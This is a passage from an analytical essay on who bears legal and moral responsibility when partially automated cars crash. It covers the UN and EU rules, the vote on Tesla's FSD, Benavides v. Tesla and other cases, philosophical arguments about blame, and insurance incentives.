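A look at the road can count as renewed attention after as little as 0.2 seconds, as with BlueCruise. The UN text also requires manufacturers to have a strategy for drivers who repeatedly look away for short periods, but manufacturers can choose the strategy. According to the text, the monitoring can't detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

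Later amendments let the car do more but leave the driver's responsibility unchanged. In January 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles adopted a draft "02 series" of changes and sent it on for a vote in June (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, 2026). According to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, the draft would let a car overtake without first asking the driver, who could have her hands off the wheel on motorways but not on other roads. A further draft from April, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would let cars travelling at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads not ask drivers to put their hands on the wheel.

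Norway's representative welcomed the draft's better driver monitoring but warned that the other changes might bring these systems too close to automated driving. ETSC's automation specialist, Frank Mütze, objected that the driver would remain fully legally responsible while the car did more of the driving.

His objection is fair. When a car starts to overtake without her input, the driver has less time to work out what it is doing and whether it is safe than if she had started the manoeuvre herself. Hands-free driving also removes the feel of the wheel. But a car that monitors her eyes may keep her more attentive than one that only checks for hands, and the evidence on Autopilot's hand checks was poor. The chair of the task force that drafted the changes said they were meant to cover new uses, not to correct safety faults in earlier versions.

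### Tesla's system and the vote in Brussels

The most contested use of these rules is for the European version of Tesla's FSD, which the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, provisionally approved on 10 April 2026. According to Infobae's *La Unión Europea podría votar el 15 de diciembre* (2026), the RDW stressed that the system is not self-driving, and that the driver remains responsible and must be able to take the wheel back immediately.

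Eleven other EU countries have since recognised the approval, most recently Italy on 19 November. An approval for the whole EU needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026), from a site for Tesla enthusiasts, did the arithmetic:

| Countries in favour | Number | Share of EU population |
|---|---|---|
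| The 12 that already allow the system | 12 | 28.6% |
| With Germany | 13 | 47.1% |
| With Germany and France | 14 | 62.4% |
| Needed | 15 | 65% |

A country can recognise the Dutch approval without committing to vote for an EU approval in Brussels. Germany has said it will support an EU approval. In return, Infobae reports, Tesla changed the system's name in Europe from "Full Self-Driving" to "Tesla Assisted Driving" and reduced how far drivers can set the car to exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%. In June, Sweden had asked the EU to reject the system unless Tesla stopped letting drivers set it to exceed the limit at all.

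France's position is less certain. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* reports that France has said it won't authorise the system as it stands, while Tesla Mag writes that the government hasn't made its position public. If France doesn't support the approval, Spain and Poland together could supply the missing votes.

The committee of national experts meets on 15 December 2026. Its draft agenda lists the system "with possible vote" for the first time, but the committee could still postpone the decision. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, also describes the vote only as possible. *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reports that the European Commission wants further safety changes before an EU-wide approval. If the EU rejects the system, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months, as would the national approvals based on it, according to the Danish road authority, cited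 by TechCentral.ie.

The public can see little of the safety case. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the RDW sealed its review at Tesla's request. The Dutch said in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometres with the software "without any relevant incidents". At the American rate of 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 31 crashes over that distance. The system and its drivers may have done very well, or "relevant" may exclude many incidents, but we can't tell which without a definition of the word.

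A vote in favour would make many more people subject to the Level 2 driver's duty, but the duty itself would stay the same. The vote also wouldn't automatically change national traffic law. Ireland, for instance, passed its own measure this year to let drivers take their hands off the wheel in limited circumstances.

### Level 2 in the United States and China

No US authority approves a Level 2 system before it goes on sale, and no federal safety standard specifies how well one must perform, when it must not engage or how early it must warn the driver. Federal regulators often act only after cars are on the road, as they did with the Autopilot recall. Europe checks systems in advance, but ETSC criticises it for having no central agency to investigate crashes involving them.

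In the United States, state traffic law treats the person supervising a Level 2 system as the driver. The general duties of a driver therefore apply, and a typical one is California's basic speed law, which forbids driving faster than is reasonable for the weather, visibility and traffic. The commuter would break this law by letting the car hold 70 mph in fog, even though the software was controlling the speed.

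That duty requires her to drive slowly enough, but not necessarily to switch off the automation. She could comply by lowering the set speed and supervising closely. To decide whether to disengage as well, she would have to know whether the system can still detect its surroundings, and she can't learn that from the law or the manual.

China follows the UN's work but does not simply copy it, and its own mandatory standards take effect in 2027. In January 2026, China's representative asked the working party why it kept amending Regulation 171 and whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. In May, China's expert said the "highway-like road" concept was incompatible with the country's road classification.

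### The duties compared

The ten seconds and the automatic stop in the table's entries for Germany and Japan come from Regulation 157. The entries for Britain describe the scheme in the 2024 Act.

| Rules | What triggers the duty to take over? | Must the driver notice it unaided? | Time allowed | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, Regulation 171 | A warning, or any situation the system handles badly | Yes | None set, since she is already responsible | The car stops if it judges her disengaged, but otherwise may drive on |
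| Level 2, United States | The ordinary duty to drive safely | Yes | None set | Depends on the car |
| Level 3, Germany | A request, or obvious circumstances | Only if it is obvious | No culpable delay | The car stops, normally at least 10 s after a request. Without a request, it drives on |
| Level 3, Japan | The conditions of use no longer hold | She must be able to | Immediately | As in Germany |
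| Level 3, Britain | A transition demand | No | The transition period | Her immunity ends, and the car must deal with the situation safely |
| Level 3, Shenzhen | A request, or a state unsuitable for automation | Yes | Immediately | Depends on the car |

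## Is it fair to blame the driver, and could a driver be obliged to switch automation on?

It is fair to blame a driver for a crash with the automation on if she could have seen the problem and acted in time, or if it was her own fault that she couldn't. Most of the drivers in the best-known American cases meet that test, but that doesn't clear the companies that built the cars. A duty to switch automation on would need good evidence that the automation is safer than the driver, and nobody yet has that evidence for Level 2.

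### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot near his home in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple who owned it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) lists the facts that the two sides largely accepted before the trial. Many of them count against McGee:

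- If he had been watching, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, which is 11 seconds at 62 mph.
- He knew that Autopilot would not stop for stop signs.
- He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the 45 mph limit that Autopilot applied on such roads.
- In three months of ownership, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, put the car in park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot.

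Other facts count against Tesla. The manual said that automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on this two-lane country road. The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, yet it neither braked nor sounded an alarm. Tesla had recorded the lockouts but had not significantly restricted his use of the system. McGee testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

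Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before the crash and showed a visual alert. Even if McGee had seen the alert and immediately braked at full force, he would have hit the Tahoe at about 25 mph, assuming the same deceleration as in the earlier examples.

Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible. Judge Beth Bloom did not think his admissions settled the matter, "particularly given McGee's testimony that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision", as Stempel (2025) reports in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*. She let the jury decide whether Tesla had designed the car defectively and failed to warn drivers, but dismissed two other claims.

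In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee, who was not a defendant in this case. According to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026), Tesla owed $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. It had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial. The $43 million is Tesla's third of about $130 million in total losses. Punitive damages punish Tesla's own conduct, so the jury did not reduce them for McGee's share of the fault.

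Juries have also sided with Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. The driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared the company. The victims in *Benavides* had not chosen to use Autopilot and could not supervise it, which probably made it harder for Tesla to put all the blame on the driver.

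### Could a better car have stopped him?

The plaintiffs said the car lacked a lockout on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside its lane. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) replied that no car in the world had all of them in 2019 and that none could have prevented the crash. It warned that verdicts like this one would discourage carmakers from offering new safety features.

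The first reply is weaker than it sounds, because General Motors had been selling Super Cruise since 2017 with both a lockout on unmapped roads and a camera that watched the driver. Tesla has a better argument about the braking. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which other business groups joined, argues that a car braking for objects outside its lane would also brake for imaginary threats and could be hit from behind. Ford made a similar trade-off with BlueCruise.

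Even the plaintiffs' experts could not be certain that a different design would have saved Benavides. They accepted that a lockout would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone in any car. But one of them, Mary Cummings, thought the changes Tesla made in its 2023 recall would "probably" have prevented the crash, because the car would have suspended his access to Autopilot. That seems a reasonable guess, since he had been locked out 23 times in three months.

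Tesla's warning about innovation assumes that Autopilot saves lives overall, but the crash studies discussed earlier found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. If a feature mostly adds comfort, society loses less when a carmaker delays it until the safeguards are ready.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). Tesla appealed. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce the total from $243 million to about $170 million.

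The victims' side answered in September that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Autopilot's marketing had misled McGee about the system's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). On 9 November Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict, again blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

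### When the driver is the defendant

A criminal court decides only whether the defendant is guilty and cannot divide fault by percentages as a civil jury can. In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla left a motorway in Gardena, California, on Autopilot, ran a red light at 74 mph and killed two people in another car. A Tesla engineer testified that the car's sensors had registered a hand on the wheel, but nobody had touched the brakes in the six minutes before the crash. Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation.

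In March 2018 Rafaela Vasquez was working alone in an Uber test car, a Volvo, in Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Vasquez had been looking at her phone. The NTSB found that Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one.

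The NTSB gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, and received three years' supervised probation. She did neglect her job, but Uber's decisions had left safety entirely dependent on her.

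### The Fairfield crash

Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. They were guarding the scene of an earlier crash, with cones, flares and flashing lights around them. The 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on.

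Much of this still depends on his own account. Digital Trends reports that investigators had not independently confirmed that FSD was active at impact, and that the California Highway Patrol had not released the car's model or software version. It is also unclear whether the car warned him or detected that he was asleep. The car's logs could settle some of these questions.

Authorities had not announced any charges when Hindustan Times covered the crash, but the highway patrol had already written that technology "does not relieve drivers of their responsibility to safely operate their vehicles". That is right about the law at Level 2, but it leaves open whether the car's monitoring should have detected a sleeping driver first.

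### The argument from ability

The philosophical principle that "ought implies can" means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. A driver therefore has a duty to take over only if she could have known that she needed to and could have acted in time. Much of the evidence in the earlier sections concerns one of these conditions. For example, she may not know that she needs to take over when glare blinds the camera but not her, and she may not have time to act if the alarm sounds when the car is ten metres behind a lorry.

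Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin applied this idea to self-driving cars in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015). They considered holding the person in the car responsible for a crash because she had a duty to intervene. That could be fair as long as people can foresee danger and act to prevent it. But once a car drives itself nearly all the time, few people could stay alert enough to intervene, and punishing them for failing would be unfair. Such a duty would also make self-driving cars much less useful, since a blind or drunk passenger could not fulfil it.

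They suggested that the users of such cars share the cost of crashes, through compulsory insurance or a tax, because every user imposes a risk on others. Victims would then receive compensation without anyone having to find a passenger at fault. This is a good solution for Level 4. At Level 2, it could pay for the damage, but it would not settle whether somebody like McGee did wrong.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish worries that people blame whoever was nearest to a failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the same way, a human operator may absorb the blame when an automated system she barely controlled fails, which protects the system's reputation and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France 447. Vasquez's case also fits, at least in part.

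The label "driver distraction" can have this effect unintentionally. The Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors' *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles* examines the 2018 Mountain View crash, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a damaged crash barrier while its driver was using a game on his phone. The NTSB included distraction in the probable cause. The institute objects that a person can only be distracted from something he is doing, and the driver had largely stopped driving. It prefers "inattention" because that word prompts people to ask why he had stopped.

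The institute attributes the driver's behaviour partly to his familiarity with the car. The NTSB had concluded that familiarity played no part, since he knew how to work the car, but the institute argues that months of trouble-free driving may have led him to trust it too much. It still calls him neglectful, so it doesn't treat this explanation as an excuse.

### The argument for blaming the driver

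The driver chose to switch the system on and could have driven by hand. Every Tesla driver who engaged automatic steering in a car like McGee's saw a message to keep her hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Unlike the engineers, who made their decisions months or years earlier, the driver is also there to see the fog, the roadworks or the child on the pavement.

If the law excused drivers whenever automation made them complacent, they would have less reason to resist complacency. Drivers do respond to consequences. Those in the month-long Tesla trial learned to avoid lockouts, though not by paying more attention.

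Warnings don't reach everybody, however. In a German survey that Tesla commissioned, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought that the car could drive itself. At that rate, a fleet of a million cars with one driver each would have about 70,000 drivers who believed this. A carmaker that knows this can't assume the warning is enough, even if it can fairly blame the other 93% when they ignore it.

McGee's 23 lockouts support both sides, because each one warned him and gave Tesla a record of a driver misusing its product. Shares of compensation have to add up to 100%, so a jury that assigns more to Tesla assigns less to McGee. But blame has no fixed total, so Tesla could have been very careless without making McGee any less careless. He could have looked up at any time during the last 11 seconds.

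### A sleeping driver and a blinded camera

The argument from ability doesn't excuse a sleeping driver if he could have avoided falling asleep, even though he can't see an obstacle or brake for it while he sleeps. A driver who feels drowsy can usually stop before he falls asleep. Philosophers call it tracing when we follow a person's inability back to an earlier choice and blame him for that choice. We blame drunk drivers for the same reason, even if they are too drunk to steer.

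If the Fairfield driver's account is true, he deserves much of the blame by either argument. But supervising a car that almost never needs help is dull work, and dull work late at night makes people sleepy. The carmaker can foresee that, and it has a camera monitoring the driver's face. According to Digital Trends, Tesla's manual says that this monitoring does not work in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. If the car couldn't monitor him at midnight but let him carry on, Tesla would share the blame.

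The commuter driving in low sun is awake, with her eyes on the road and her hands near the wheel. Glare has blinded her car's camera, and the car gives no warning. She can clearly see a queue of stopped cars ahead, but she expects her car to brake, as it always has.

The later the car usually brakes, the less time she has to realise that it won't. At 60 mph, a car that brakes gently at 3 m/s² has to start 120 metres before the queue. She could still stop from 51 metres by braking hard, so she has about 2.6 seconds after the car should have braked to notice and start braking herself. If the car normally brakes at 4 m/s², it starts 90 metres away and she has only 1.4 seconds.

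With the invented response times used earlier, about a third of drivers would be too late in the first car and three-quarters in the second. Those times were for people responding to an alarm. An attentive driver might be faster because she is already watching, or slower because her only cue is that the car has not begun to slow down.

Most of the blame should go to the carmaker, because it decided how late the car would brake and knows much more than the driver about what glare does to its cameras. She has done nearly everything anyone could ask of a supervisor. Braking earlier than the car every time, as a defender of the strict view would have her do, would be safe, but then the automation would never deal with a queue, and few owners use it like that. She also can't tell when glare affects the camera, which answers the objection that she should have switched the automation off in the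 low sun.

The law on Level 2 treats these two drivers alike, since both were responsible throughout. A court can still consider the difference when it decides whether a driver was negligent or what share of the damages the carmaker should pay.

### Would it be wrong to drive by hand?

If automation becomes safer than people, a driver who leaves it off may also be at fault. In *When Human Beings Are Like Drunk Robots* (2017), Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argued that it is unethical to sell driverless cars as long as they are more dangerous than human drivers, but that manual driving should be illegal once they pose less risk to other people than human drivers do. We would not allow a robot on the road if it drove as badly as a drunk, and an ordinary human would be just as bad a driver compared with a much safer machine.

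Their argument concerns fully driverless cars. They thought that systems needing human supervision were likely to be dangerous when ordinary drivers used them, so their argument does not support a duty to switch on a Level 2 system. Julian Müller and Jan Gogoll considered a ban on manual driving in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?* (2020).

One objection to a ban on manual driving is that people should be free to drive. This is weak if it means a right to endanger others, because the law already forbids driving drunk or at 100 mph past a school. The objection is stronger if it is about how much risk the law should allow. The existence of a safer alternative has never been enough to make something illegal, and we let people ride motorcycles, drive old cars without modern brakes and take the wheel at 18, although each of these is riskier than an available alternative.

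The extra risk from driving by hand is small for one driver but large for a country. With the invented rates used earlier, a driver has two crashes per million ordinary miles and the automation has one. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year by hand therefore causes one extra crash per century, which seems too little to justify banning her from driving by hand. But Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so if everybody drove by hand, there would be three million extra crashes every year. Governments often regulate small individual risks for this reason, as they do with seat belts and exhaust fumes.

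Another objection is that the benefit is unproven, and that automation could be safer on average but still worse for most drivers. Suppose nine out of ten drivers have one crash per million miles and the tenth has 11, for an average of two. Automation with 1.5 crashes per million miles would have a lower crash rate than the average, but a higher one than 90% of the drivers.

| Rule | Crashes per million miles |
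|---|---|
| Everyone drives by hand | 2.00 |
| Everyone must use automation | 1.50 |
| Only the riskiest tenth must use it | 1.05 |

Requiring everyone to switch automation on would prevent a quarter of the crashes but make most people's driving worse, whereas requiring it only of the riskiest drivers would prevent nearly half. A court could impose this duty on people with several speeding convictions, for example, much as some courts make drink-drivers fit a breathalyser that locks the ignition. It would work only with a car that needs no supervision, since a reckless driver is probably also a poor supervisor.

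The argument from ability applies here too. A Level 4 car could signal when it was ready to drive, much as pilots learn from instruments and announcements when to keep the autopilot on. The driver of a Level 2 car would have to judge for herself whether conditions were good enough, and whether they would stay good long enough to justify two handoffs. It would be unfair to punish her for leaving automation off when researchers can't yet show that she should have switched it on.

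### Half price per mile

Even without a law, insurers can encourage drivers to use automation. On 21 January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade (2026) announced a policy, starting in Arizona, that cuts the price per mile by about 50% while Tesla's FSD is on, saying this reflected "what the data shows to be significantly reduced risk". By June the discount had reached Indiana and applied to "every mile driven" with FSD, according to CollisionWeek's *Lemonade Expands Autonomous Car Insurance for Tesla FSD to Indiana* (2026). In October, Lemonade extended it to Teslas with an older computer.

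In IBTimes UK's *Tesla Drivers Get 50% Insurance Cut*, Lemonade's president, Shai Wininger, says that a car that sees in every direction and "never gets drowsy" can't be compared to a human. But Lemonade is insuring the car together with the human who supervises FSD, and the Fairfield driver's account suggests that a supervisor can get very drowsy.

Lemonade's discount is better evidence than an advertisement, because an insurer that sets its prices too low loses money. But the evidence is still a company's account of its own data. Easier roads may partly explain why claims on FSD miles are cheaper, and Lemonade may also be accepting losses to win customers.

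FSD costs $99 a month in the United States, or $1,188 a year. If insurance is half price for miles driven with FSD on, a driver saves that much only if those miles would otherwise have cost her $2,376 to insure. If she normally pays 8 cents a mile (an invented price), she would have to drive 29,700 miles a year with FSD on. The discount alone will persuade few people to subscribe. But for someone who already has FSD, a mile driven by hand costs twice as much to insure as a mile with FSD on.

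This is a much gentler push than a ban, and it leaves the commuter free to drive by hand if she thinks it worth the money. One bad side effect is that, if the discount covers every mile with FSD on, she pays 4 cents more for each foggy mile she drives by hand. That probably isn't enough to make her risk her life by leaving FSD on, but an insurer that wanted her to switch at the right times could charge the lower price in fog whether she or FSD was driving.
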